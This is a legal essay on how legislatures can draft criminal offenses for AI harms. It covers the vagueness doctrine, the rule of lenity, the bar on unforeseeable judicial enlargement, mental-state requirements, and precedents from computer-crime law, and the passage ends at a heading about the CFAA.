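# Drafting Criminal Offenses for AI Harms: Vagueness, Lenity and Technological Change

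## The legal tests a criminal statute must pass

An AI harm offense is a crime defined as making, releasing or using an artificial intelligence system in a way that causes or risks harm. A legislature might make it a crime to extract money with a cloned voice, or to release a model knowing that it will help people build weapons. The defendant may be the developer who built the system, the deployer who put it into service, or the user who gave it instructions.

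Prosecutors may rely on a criminal offense for decades, while the AI systems it concerns change within months. Wording that fits only the products available at enactment will soon miss the conduct that worried the legislature. Broader wording solves that problem but makes the offense vaguer, and someone deciding whether to release a system must be able to tell from the text whether doing so is a crime.

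American courts apply three rules to criminal statutes, and wording that satisfies one can still fail another. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court strikes down a law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Under the rule of lenity, the law survives, but the court reads an ambiguous phrase in the defendant's favor, which narrows the offense. Under the bar on unforeseeable judicial enlargement, a court may not punish a defendant based on a new, broader reading that nobody could have expected, so that defendant goes free.

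### Vagueness

The usual source for the vagueness test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). California made it a crime to loiter without apparent reason and then refuse to identify oneself to the police. A state appeals court had interpreted the law to require "credible and reliable" identification. Officers stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about fifteen times in less than two years. Prosecutors charged him twice and won one conviction. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for seven of the nine justices, held the law void for vagueness. She wrote that a legislature must define a crime clearly enough for ordinary people to understand, and in a way that does not encourage "arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

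O'Connor treated the danger of arbitrary enforcement as the more important half of the test. The California law contained no standard for judging whether an identification was good enough. At oral argument, the state's lawyers explained that a jogger without papers might have to answer questions about his route, or might only have to give a name and address, depending on the officer. A crime of deploying an "unsafe AI system" would have the same flaw if the statute set no measure of safety, because the prosecutor would choose one after the event.

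Due process does not require impossible clarity, but O'Connor remarked that more precise wording was neither impossible nor impractical in Lawson's case. In an AI offense, the description of the machine changes fastest, while a legislature can usually describe the injury or the forbidden act quite exactly. This weakens the argument a drafter could make that fast-moving technology makes precision impractical.

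A defendant can challenge a statute for vagueness in two ways. A facial challenge attacks the whole statute, and if it succeeds, the state cannot prosecute anyone under it. An as-applied challenge attacks only the statute's use against one defendant's conduct. A June 2026 gun-rights case illustrates this narrower kind of win, although it did not involve vagueness. The justices ruled for a Texas man who had admitted to smoking marijuana regularly, limiting the federal ban without abolishing it, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court allows some marijuana users to own guns* (2026).

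The justices have disagreed about when a facial challenge for vagueness can succeed. In *Kolender*, Justice Byron White, dissenting, argued that a court should hold a law vague on its face only if it is vague in every possible application, whether or not it regulates constitutionally protected conduct. O'Connor answered that the Court requires more certainty in criminal laws than in others, and had sometimes struck down a criminal law that could conceivably have been applied validly. She also noted that a law can be challenged on its face if it reaches a substantial amount of protected conduct, a problem called overbreadth in speech cases.

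In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court justices allowed a facial challenge to a city loitering ordinance because it was criminal, required no guilty state of mind, and infringed protected liberty. They contrasted it with a law that merely regulates business behavior and requires a guilty mind, which faces a milder vagueness test. Drafters can use these factors as a checklist. An offense aimed at companies that put AI systems on the market, with proof of knowledge required, would fall near the milder end of that range, while one that applies to any person who shares a synthetic image, whatever they knew, would fall near the stricter end.

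### Narrowing instead of striking down

Federal judges rarely strike down a vague federal statute if they can save it with a narrowing construction, which means interpreting it to cover less. In *Vagueness Avoidance*, Johnson (2024) found at least one occasion for a narrowing construction in each of the previous ten Supreme Court terms.

*Skilling v. United States* (2010) is the best-known example. The Court had earlier confined the federal crime of mail fraud to schemes against property. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025) recounts that Congress responded by extending mail and wire fraud to cover "honest services". That phrase could apply to almost any breach of duty by an employee or official. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, argued that it was void for vagueness. The Court kept the provision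 but narrowed it to schemes involving bribes or kickbacks. Prosecutors had accused Skilling of misleading shareholders about Enron's finances but had not alleged any bribe, so the provision no longer covered his conduct.

Joel Johnson, a law professor at Pepperdine University, explains the technique by distinguishing ambiguous terms from vague ones. An ambiguous term has a few possible meanings, and a judge picks one. A vague term has practically innumerable possible applications, so the judge has to find a core that the words plainly cover and exclude the doubtful fringe. People whose conduct falls within the core cannot complain that they had no notice, and the statute no longer reaches conduct in the fringe.

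This method works only if the statute has a core. In *Skilling* the justices found one in decades of earlier fraud cases that Congress had meant to revive. A new AI offense would have no such cases, so a judge would have only the text and any evidence of what the legislature intended. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the justices found no workable core in a clause about crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury, and they struck the clause down.

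State legislatures can rely less than Congress on federal courts to save a vague statute. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Kolender*, a federal court reviewing a state law must accept the state courts' interpretation, so it cannot narrow the law itself. California's courts had already interpreted the statute in that case to require "credible and reliable" identification, and the Supreme Court held that this requirement was too vague.

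### Lenity from 1820 to now

The rule of lenity, whose older name is strict construction, is the practice of reading a criminal statute no more broadly than its words plainly require. Thumma, in *State Anti-Lenity Statutes and Judicial Resistance* (2020), traces it to England, where defendants who could read had long been able to avoid hanging through a privilege called benefit of clergy. As Parliament withdrew the privilege from more and more crimes, judges began to read capital statutes as narrowly as they could.

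Chief Justice John Marshall gave the rule of lenity its American form in *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820). A man had killed a sailor on an American ship in the Tigris River in China, and the federal statute punished manslaughter on the "high seas". The government argued that Congress could hardly have meant to leave killings on rivers unpunished. Marshall accepted that the argument had force but held that the statute did not cover the killing, because a river is not the high seas and it is for the legislature to define a crime. He based strict reading of penal laws on concern for individual rights and on the separation of powers. He also cautioned that courts should not read a penal law so strictly that they defeat the legislature's obvious intention.

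Over the twentieth century the rule of strict construction lost most of its strength. *Major-Questions Lenity* (Johnson 2025) attributes this to a Supreme Court that had come to care more about the purposes of legislation and found strict construction a nuisance. The justices renamed the rule lenity and applied it only when nothing else had settled a statute's meaning. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1974), the Court wrote that lenity applies where a statute contains a "grievous ambiguity or uncertainty". According to *Reviving lenity* (Harawa 2025), the opinion offered little explanation for the phrase, and the Court has never made clear what makes an ambiguity grievous.

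Two justices debated lenity in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wooden v. United States* (2022). William Wooden had burgled ten storage units in one building in one night. Years later, he faced a fifteen-year minimum sentence for possessing a gun, which applied only if he had previously committed at least three serious crimes on different "occasions". The Court's opinion held that the ten burglaries were a single occasion and did not discuss lenity.

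Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it through lenity. In his view, judges should resolve any reasonable doubt about the application of a penal law in the defendant's favor. He acknowledged that if judges cannot stretch an unclear law to cover problems the legislature failed to foresee, some cases will fall outside the law and the legislature will have to act again. Those consequences could be serious for AI offenses. Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended the grievous ambiguity standard. He wrote that a judge who uses every tool of interpretation will nearly always find a best reading, so lenity "rarely if ever" applies. He worried that a lower threshold would produce inconsistent results, because judges differ about what counts as ambiguous. He preferred to protect fair warning through the presumption that the government must prove a guilty state of mind.

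The two differ on when courts should apply lenity. *On Lenity*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*, notes that Gorsuch would have courts apply it before they consider legislative history or purpose. Suppose an AI statute leaves it unclear whether "system" includes the software around a model, and a committee report shows that the legislators thought it did. A judge following Gorsuch would rule for the defendant without consulting the report.

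Courts currently use both standards. Harawa found that every federal court of appeals has applied each of them at some time, and the full Fifth Circuit has observed that the Supreme Court does not appear to have decided which one governs. In *Hewitt v. United States* (June 2025), the justices split 5–4 over whether shorter gun sentences applied to people awaiting resentencing. The dissenters conceded that the grammar left some room for either reading, yet the Court did not take up lenity. Hamilton notes this with some surprise in *The Future of Criminal Statutory Interpretation* (2025). In *Barrett v. United States* (January 2026), the Court ruled 9–0 for a defendant, according to the Supreme Court Case Tracker, and the summary on Oyez, a site that follows the Court, describes reasoning from the statute's text and structure. As of December 2026, the Court still appears not to have settled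 which standard governs. A drafter should assume that an ambiguity might lose the prosecution its case, though a defense lawyer should not count on that.

### Major-questions lenity

Defendants keep winning in the Supreme Court, but on grounds other than lenity. Johnson counted 27 Supreme Court decisions between the 2013 and 2022 terms that read a federal penal statute narrowly. The Court did not firmly rely on lenity in any of them, and it definitively relied on some general presumption in favor of narrowness in only eight. The rest depended on the wording of the particular statute, including *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which interpreted the main federal computer-crime law. Johnson argues that this gives lower courts no rule to follow, so they go on accepting prosecutors' broad readings.

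Johnson's remedy, major-questions lenity, borrows from administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Major-questions lenity would require the same of prosecutors who advance a far-reaching reading of a criminal statute. Unlike ordinary lenity, it would apply at the start of the analysis and could limit language that is broad but unambiguous.

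Johnson sees early signs of it in two decisions. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the justices refused to treat padded medical bills as aggravated identity theft merely because they carried a patient's identification number. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), prosecutors charged a man who had entered the Capitol on January 6, 2021 with obstructing an official proceeding, which carries a maximum of twenty years in prison. The obstruction provision is next to a ban on destroying documents. Chief Justice John Roberts confined it to impairing records, objects and other things used in a proceeding, and quoted *Wiltberger* in support.

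There are reasons to doubt that this will become a rule. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in *Fischer* with two colleagues, thought Congress had deliberately written a broad provision and that courts should respect it. Johnson also admits that deciding which questions are "major" could be as subjective as deciding which statutes are ambiguous, and suggests the severity of the penalty as a firmer trigger. The proposal is a professor's, and no court has adopted it by name. But an AI offense with broad wording and a long maximum sentence is the kind of statute that courts would treat this way. A legislature that wants such breadth would do well to say so in the text and reserve the heaviest penalties for the narrower forms of the crime.

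### States that reject strict construction

Most American prosecutions happen in state courts, where strict construction may not be the starting point. A dozen states have statutes that abolish it for their criminal codes, according to Thumma, a judge on the Arizona Court of Appeals. Oregon enacted the model for these statutes in 1864. The Texas version tells judges to read the code by the "fair import" of its terms, to promote justice and carry out the code's objectives. Congress has never passed a general law of this kind for federal crimes.

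Anti-lenity statutes should help the drafter of an AI offense, since under them judges should interpret the offense according to its purpose when applying it to new systems. But judges have been slow to accept these statutes. Thumma found some decisions in which the anti-lenity statute determined the outcome and others in which judges tried to reconcile it with lenity, which he thinks cannot be done. A few raised concerns about due process or the separation of powers, although no court had struck down such a statute when he wrote. By far the largest group either mentioned the statute without analysis or applied strict construction as if the statute did not exist.

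Even where judges follow a state statute abolishing the rule of lenity, the vagueness doctrine and the bar on unforeseeable judicial enlargement of criminal statutes still apply, because they come from the Constitution.

### Unforeseeable enlargement

That bar comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964). In March 1960 two Black college students sat down in the whites-only restaurant section of a South Carolina drugstore and refused to leave when asked. There was no sign saying the section was whites-only. The state convicted them of trespass under a statute that forbade entering another's land after notice not to enter, though they had received no notice before entering. The state supreme court upheld the convictions by reading the statute to cover staying after being asked to leave, an interpretation it first announced in 1961.

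The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Brennan wrote that when a court unforeseeably enlarges a statute and applies it to past conduct, the effect is exactly like that of an ex post facto law, which makes an act criminal after someone has done it. The Constitution forbids legislatures to pass such laws, and courts may not reach the same result by interpretation. Brennan relied on the state's decisions on the statute in the 95 years before 1961, which had uniformly emphasized notice before entry. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Court applied the same principle to federal judges.

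Brennan considered this kind of unexpected judicial expansion a worse wrong than ordinary vagueness. The reader of a vague statute at least suspects trouble, while a narrow and precise one "lulls the potential defendant into a false sense of security". In an AI statute, a tight technical definition is the best defense against a vagueness challenge, but it also leaves a court the least room to extend the statute when the technology changes. The rule bars only readings that are unexpected and indefensible in light of the earlier law, so courts may still apply a general word to a new instance of the same thing.

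In European law, Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without law, covers much of this. The European Court of Human Rights reads it to require that a crime be clearly defined and foreseeable, and held in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) that courts must not extend criminal law by analogy to a defendant's detriment. In *S.W. v. United Kingdom* (1995), the Court held that judges may still clarify an offense case by case if the result is consistent with the essence of the offense and people could reasonably have foreseen it.

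### The mental element

Kavanaugh's preferred protection is the mental element, or mens rea, the state of mind the prosecution must prove. American courts often borrow their levels of mens rea from the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal codes. The Congressional Research Service summarizes these levels together with strict liability. In the table's example, a hypothetical firm releases an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and the agent erases a hospital's records.

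| Level | What the prosecution must prove | The firm that released the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The defendant acted and wanted the result | Released it in order to erase the records |
| Knowledge | The defendant was practically certain of the result without necessarily wanting it | Wanted sales, but knew the records would go |
| Recklessness | The defendant was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway | Saw the agent delete files in testing and shipped it regardless |
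| Negligence | The defendant was unaware of the risk, but a reasonable person would have seen it | Never ran a test that any careful firm would have run |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the defendant's mind | Released it, and the records are gone |

If Congress leaves out the mental element, courts will generally require at least knowledge. They accept strict liability only for a limited class of regulatory offenses, and they generally regard negligence as too little for criminal punishment. A statute meant to reach reckless firms will therefore probably miss them if it does not specify recklessness.

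### One bad sentence under all three tests

Take this invented offense: "Whoever uses a chatbot in an irresponsible manner affecting another person is guilty of a felony."

The phrase "irresponsible manner" makes the offense vague. The sentence gives no standard for judging responsibility, and nearly everything people do with a chatbot affects someone. A prosecutor could charge a student who submits a machine-written essay, or a doctor who asks for a second opinion, and decline to charge a neighbor who did the same. Reading in a knowledge requirement would not help much, since a person can know they are using a chatbot and have no idea whether a jury will call the use irresponsible. A federal judge might try to save the offense by limiting it to a core of conduct, perhaps fraud or physical injury, but nothing in the sentence favors one over the other, so the court would likely strike down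 the whole offense.

If the legislature repairs that part, the crime becomes using a chatbot to obtain money by deception. A start-up might then rent its chatbot to a gang of swindlers, knowing what they do with it. It is plausible to read "use" as covering the start-up or as covering only the gang, so the word is ambiguous in Johnson's sense. Under Gorsuch's approach, the start-up wins if the text leaves a reasonable doubt. Under Kavanaugh's, the judge would go on to consider the neighboring sections and the legislative record, and might well find enough there to convict. The gang is guilty under either approach, because lenity narrows the offense without invalidating it.

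The remaining problem is the word "chatbot." Imagine a man who sets an AI agent to file false insurance claims through web forms. The agent runs on a schedule and never converses with anyone. To carry out the law's purpose, a state supreme court holds for the first time that "chatbot" means any AI system. If no earlier decision pointed that way, *Bouie* protects this defendant, and his conviction under this offense must be overturned. The court may still apply its reading to people who file such claims after the ruling, because the published decision gives them the warning that the statute's wording lacked.

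## Deciding whether a new offense is needed

A legislature that wants to punish a harmful use of AI should first check whether existing law punishes it, as it often does. For example, a man who clones a woman's voice to get money out of her parents has committed fraud, and the prosecutor does not have to prove anything about the software.

### Finding the element that fails

Every crime consists of elements, the separate facts that the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt. To test for a gap in existing law, the drafter picks one specific case of AI conduct, lists the elements of the closest existing crimes, and checks the conduct against each one. If the conduct meets every element of some crime, a new offense would only duplicate it. If not, the unmet element usually shows what kind of change the law needs. The table applies the test to five crimes in their usual American form.

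| Existing crime | What the prosecution must prove | AI conduct that may escape | Element that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | A scheme to get money or property through material lies, intent to defraud, and an interstate electronic communication | Cloning a candidate's voice to keep voters at home | Money or property |
| Homicide | Conduct that causes a death, with a guilty state of mind | Releasing a medical chatbot whose fatal advice nobody at the firm foresaw | Mental element |
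| Reckless endangerment | Conscious disregard of a risk of death or serious injury | Releasing an AI agent that may wipe customers' bank records | Danger to life or limb |
| Computer intrusion | Access to a computer without authorization | Talking a bank's public chatbot into revealing a customer's details | Arguably, lack of authorization |
| Obscenity | Distribution of sexual material that appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and has no serious value | Circulating a fake nude picture of a colleague | Patently offensive sexual conduct |

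Other statutes may already cover a harm that this table shows as a gap. Many states separately punish people who deceive voters, for example, and many now punish sexual deepfakes, so the drafter has to check related statutes too.

A criminal case against an AI developer is usually weakest on the mental element. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practicing lawyers, explains that developers often cannot predict what a generative model will produce, which makes it hard to prove that they knew of the harm. Prosecutors have had the same trouble with older products. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and did not fix it because they wanted to save money, but the jury acquitted. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors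 found no basis for charging the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Neither case revealed a gap in the criminal law. Indiana had a homicide offense that fit the accusation, but the jurors did not find the recklessness it required. A new crime of recklessly releasing a dangerous AI system would still require prosecutors to prove recklessness. Drafters should therefore ask whether a prosecution failed because of the law or the evidence, since new wording can fix only a problem with the law.

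Existing law leaves a gap when a company's product helps other people commit crimes. An accomplice must intend the crime to succeed, and knowing about it is generally not enough. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, despite what the indictment described as repeated official warnings. The department dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge had reportedly doubted that it could prove intent. It did win convictions of officers of Backpage, a classified-ads site, through jury verdicts and guilty pleas. Backpage's staff had edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting them past the site's own moderators. An AI firm that sells the same chatbot to everyone, knowing that some of its customers are swindlers, looks more like FedEx than Backpage.

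### Gaps that courts refused to fill

Computer crime cases show what happens when prosecutors stretch an old offense to cover a new technology. In the 1970s Charles Lund, a doctoral student at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, ran thousands of dollars' worth of dissertation work on the university's computer without authorization. Virginia charged him with grand larceny of the computer time, punch cards and printouts, and won a conviction.

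In *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), the Virginia Supreme Court reversed a larceny conviction over the use of a university's computer. Larceny meant taking and carrying away another person's "goods and chattels". The court read the statute strictly and held that this phrase did not cover computer time and services. The printouts were tangible, but they were worth no more to the university than scrap paper. In 1978 the state legislature defined computer time and services as property that can be stolen.

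The Supreme Court of Canada faced similar facts in *R v McLaughlin* (1980). A student at the University of Alberta had used a terminal to access the university's computer without permission. Canada's criminal code punished the theft of telecommunication services and defined telecommunication broadly enough to cover signals sent by wire. Since wires connected the terminals to the central machine, the prosecution had a plausible argument. The justices ruled for the student because the system's function was to process data, and sending signals along the wires was only incidental. Parliament made unauthorized use of a computer a crime in 1985.

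In England, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used other people's passwords to enter Prestel, British Telecom's early online information service, and got into Prince Philip's mailbox. No statute covered hacking, so prosecutors charged them with forgery, the crime of making a "false instrument". The statutory definition of an instrument included a disc, tape or other device that records or stores information. Prosecutors argued that the part of the Prestel computer that briefly held a password while checking it became a false instrument.

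A jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the House of Lords agreed in *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988). The Lords reasoned that recording or storing information means keeping it for an appreciable time so that someone can retrieve it later, and Prestel had held the passwords only for a moment. Parliament responded with the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorized access a crime in itself.

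Whiteman's *Upskirting, BitCoin, and Crime, Oh My* recounts a more recent example involving phone cameras. In 2010, Boston police arrested a trolley passenger, Michael Robertson, for aiming his phone at a seated woman to photograph up her skirt. Prosecutors charged him under the state's "Peeping Tom" statute, which punished anyone who secretly photographed a person "who is nude or partially nude" in a place and circumstance where that person would reasonably expect not to be "so photographed".

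In *Commonwealth v. Robertson* (2014), Massachusetts's highest court held that a state statute against secretly photographing nude or partially nude people did not cover pictures taken up a woman's skirt on a trolley. The statute defined partial nudity as the exposure of certain parts of the body. After consulting two dictionaries, the judges read this to mean having no clothes over those parts, so the woman, who was dressed, was not partially nude. The prosecution argued that she had shown her expectation of privacy by wearing a skirt. The judges answered that the statute concerned an expectation of not being "so photographed", which meant photographed while undressed. They called the prosecution's view of a passenger's privacy "eminently reasonable" but held that the statute did not protect it, and they cited laws in Florida and New York that did. Within days, Massachusetts added a paragraph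 to its statute covering secret pictures taken under or around a person's clothing.

The Massachusetts statute applied to photographs, videotape and electronic surveillance, so nobody doubted that it covered a phone. The prosecution failed because the victim did not fit the statute's description. Lund's case likewise depended on what a person can steal, and Gold and Schifreen's on what a person can forge. A drafter who checks only whether a statute names the right machine can miss gaps in its other terms.

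### Old laws that reached AI conduct

Other old offenses have needed no change. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, with wire fraud and related conspiracies. According to the indictment, Smith obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, had automated accounts stream them billions of times, and collected more than $10 million in royalties. The alleged lie was that real people were listening. The theory would be the same if Smith had written every song himself, so the wire fraud statute fits the case without mentioning AI.

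The answer under obscenity law is more complicated. The leading decision is *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. According to the government, Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children, and an Instagram account linked to him sent some to a minor. The government concedes that none of the images shows a real child. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene depictions of minors, and with transferring them to someone under sixteen.

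The statute dates from 2003 and covers visual depictions of any kind, including drawings and cartoons, whether or not the child exists. Its wording therefore already covered images made with Stable Diffusion when the alleged conduct took place about twenty years later. Anderegg still persuaded the trial judge to dismiss the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed on August 25, 2026. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court had held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. It later allowed states to punish home possession of images of real abused children, but in 2002 it refused to treat virtual images the same way. The appeals judges had "some concerns" about these distinctions but said that only the Supreme Court could change them. Their ruling left the other three charges in place.

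Congress cannot save the possession charge by redrafting the statute, because the obstacle is a constitutional right. A new offense that punished people for keeping obscene pictures of nonexistent children at home would face the same objection. Only the Supreme Court can change that, and some have urged it to. *7th Circuit* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's, reports that one of the Seventh Circuit judges wrote separately to say that courts would benefit from new guidance. Calvert (2026) likewise argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the justices need to clarify the law for generative AI.

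The same statute is less vulnerable to constitutional challenge outside the home. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, since the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional. Seaton's crime was receiving the images, so the decision does not conflict with *Anderegg*. In March 2026, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, stressing that the charge involved a cartoon of "no real or real looking person" (Hall and Carpenter, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

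### Wait for the courts, or legislate first?

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislatures should usually leave new technology to existing law. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how nineteenth-century courts handled elevator accidents with the ordinary rule that people must take reasonable care, while legislatures wrote detailed rules that became outdated. Minnesota, for instance, required licensed elevator attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

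Dickinson gives several reasons to expect the same of AI statutes. Legislators cannot gather the scattered, local knowledge they would need to write good rules for a changing technology. They depend on the largest companies for technical advice, and those companies shape the resulting rules. Each new statute also gives enforcers more discretion over whom to pursue, and it is hard to repeal even after the technology it describes has disappeared. Dickinson would rather have courts apply general principles to disputes as they arise, and he warns against "double banning" conduct that is already illegal. He concedes that new technology very often calls for some legal innovation, but he thinks clarifying how the old rules apply is usually enough.

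This argument is much stronger for civil law than for criminal law. Dickinson's three examples are defamation by chatbots, injuries caused by AI products, and manipulative website design. These are mainly matters for private lawsuits and consumer-protection agencies, and judges in such cases may adapt an old rule to new facts and apply it to the case before them. He mentions that New York's highest court extended conversion, the civil wrong of taking another's property, to digital records in 2007. Virginia's judges thought they had no such freedom in Lund's case, because he was facing prison. Strict construction and the bar on unforeseeable enlargement exist to stop judges from developing criminal law the way they develop the law of accidents. The flexible standards that Dickinson admires, such as reasonableness, also invite vagueness challenges when used in a criminal statute.

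Waiting to legislate is also a bigger problem in criminal law. Dickinson would let innovation proceed until it causes harm and then hold the innovator responsible. But if no existing crime covers the harm, the first person to cause it goes unpunished, because the legislature cannot apply a new offense to past conduct. That may be tolerable when the harm is small or another charge is available. It is much harder to accept when a single incident could kill many people, although such an incident would usually involve homicide too.

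Dickinson's warning about double banning also applies to crimes. A separate offense of "fraud by artificial intelligence" would protect no one whom fraud law doesn't already protect. It would give prosecutors another charge to threaten in plea negotiations and lead to disputes over whether a particular program counts as AI. Dickinson also cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a caution, because it grew from an anti-hacking law into one that could arguably cover ordinary office conduct.

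Michael Whiteman, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that legislatures must act because courts are both unwilling and badly equipped to apply old crimes to new wrongs. His oldest example is *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970), in which a man attacked a pregnant woman and killed her viable fetus. California's 1872 murder statute protected a "human being", which at common law meant someone born alive. Prosecutors argued that medicine had since advanced enough for such a fetus to survive outside the womb. The state supreme court ruled that scientific advances could not change the statute's meaning, and legislators then added the word "fetus".

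Whiteman also shows that judges can disagree about the same words. In 2016, a Florida trial judge ruled that a man who sold Bitcoin was not running a money-services business, comparing the charge to fitting a square peg in a round hole. In 2019, an appeals court held that the plain language of the statutes covered him. Contradictory rulings three years apart make it hard for people to know how to obey the law.

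But Whiteman's evidence is a small set of appeals, and disputed cases reach appeals courts far more often than easy ones. Some of it also weakens his argument. The Florida prosecution ended with the old law covering Bitcoin. In New Jersey, a court held in 2017 that a 2004 statute already covered upskirting where the victim's intimate parts were visible. Legislatures can also be slow. Connecticut legislators first took up an upskirting bill in response to *Robertson* in 2014 and did not pass one until 2019. Whiteman rejects an Australian approach under which judges may depart from the literal words of a statute to serve its purpose. The decision he relies on concerned broadcasting rules, so it is weak evidence of how far Australian judges would stretch a criminal statute.

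Dickinson is right about conduct that meets every element of an existing crime, however unusual the technology, and Whiteman is right about conduct that lacks one of those elements, so neither position works as a general rule for drafters. Legislative staff can decide which position applies by running the gap test on hypothetical cases, without waiting for an acquittal.

### Changes short of a new crime

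The smallest change is a clause stating that the use of AI is no defense. The Wyoming Legislature's *HB0102* (2026), effective July 1, 2026, provides that a person who uses an AI system to commit an offense cannot use that fact as a defense. It also provides that nothing in the criminal code prevents the code from applying to activity that AI facilitates.

Such a clause helps the prosecution when a defendant has met every element of the offense but argues that the machine did the deed. It does not supply a missing element. If Virginia had provided in 1976 that the use of a computer was no defense to larceny, Lund would still have won, because computer time would still not have been goods. The Wyoming clause also does not help against a defendant who did not know what the system would do, since that person is denying the mental element. Utah's 2024 version is a little stronger. It allows a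 conviction where a person intentionally prompts or otherwise causes a generative AI system to commit the offense, which settles whose act it was.

The second half of Wyoming's provision is useful on its own because adding AI crimes to a code can imply that the older crimes do not cover AI. The New Jersey defendant made a similar argument, claiming that failed bills against upskirting proved that the existing statute allowed it. The court rejected the argument, but a drafter can prevent such a dispute with one sentence. Any bill that creates an AI offense should probably include a provision like Wyoming's.

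Instead of creating a new offense, a legislature can raise the sentence for an existing one when the offender uses AI. Peru did this in 2025 with Law No. 32314, which amended the penal code and the computer-crimes law to treat the use of AI in committing an offense as an aggravating circumstance. This makes sense only for conduct that is already criminal and that AI makes worse, for example by letting one swindler deceive thousands of people at once. Read literally, such a provision could also cover trivial uses of AI, such as a burglar asking a chatbot when a shop closes. A drafter could tie the increase to what the AI contributed, or punish fraud more heavily when it has more victims, without mentioning AI.

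In the United States, a jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact, other than a prior conviction, that raises the maximum sentence (*Apprendi v. New Jersey*, 2000). If using artificial intelligence raised the maximum, drafters would need to define "used artificial intelligence" as carefully as an element of the crime. The vagueness doctrine also applies to statutory sentence increases, such as the one the Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson v. United States*.

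Amending a definition is enough when one word in an existing offense excludes conduct that is otherwise just like the crime. Using a computer without paying for it resembles theft, so Virginia only had to define computer time as property. A similar case for AI might be a statute against publishing intimate photographs that does not cover a synthetic image of a real person. The drafter has to check everywhere the defined term appears, because a new definition can change other crimes. Virginia's definition applied to larceny, but redefining "property" throughout the code would also change crimes such as embezzlement and robbery.

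Redefining an existing offense works badly when the new wrong is of a different kind. The British Parliament could have expanded the definition of an "instrument" to include a password held for a moment. Hackers who had only looked around would then have been guilty of forgery, which carried a maximum of ten years in prison. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 instead created a basic offense of unauthorized access, with a maximum of six months, and heavier offenses for people who meant to commit further crimes or who altered data.

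The firm that knowingly sells its chatbot to swindlers presents the same kind of problem. It has told no lies, so a wider definition of fraud would not reach it. Neither would a clause saying that AI is no defense, and a court could not add a heavier sentence because the firm has committed no crime of its own. To punish the firm for selling with that knowledge, without proof that it wanted the frauds to succeed, a legislature has to write a new offense.

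## How broad wording fared in computer-crime law

Legislators who create an offense for a specific technology must choose how broadly to word it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA, is the longest American record of that choice. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after a series of publicized hackings, and rewrote it in 1986. Prosecutors have since used it against the author of a computer worm, a student who jammed a police radio network, a woman with a fake social-media profile and a police sergeant who sold a license-plate search. In November 2025, Amazon invoked it against the maker of an AI shopping agent.

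### The text

The current version, the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, contains seven groups of offenses. The table lists the provisions behind most of the cases in this section.

| Provision | Forbidden act | What the prosecution must also prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorized access | The defendant thereby obtained information, for instance from any protected computer |
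| Section 1030(a)(4) | Knowingly accessing a protected computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access | Intent to defraud, and obtaining something of value |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" | Intentionally causing damage, without authorization, to a protected computer |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization | Recklessly causing damage |

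The other provisions deal with national secrets, intrusion into federal computers, trafficking in passwords and extortion.

The definition of "computer" covers any "electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical, or other high speed data processing device" that performs logical, arithmetic or storage functions. It includes data storage and communications facilities that work together with such a device, but excludes automated typewriters and typesetters, portable hand-held calculators and "other similar device[s]". A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which now means at least every computer on the internet.

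The statute does not define "access" or "authorization", but it defines "exceeds authorized access" as accessing a computer with authorization and using that access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Supreme Court later analyzed the word "so" in this definition at length.

### "Computer" stretched easily

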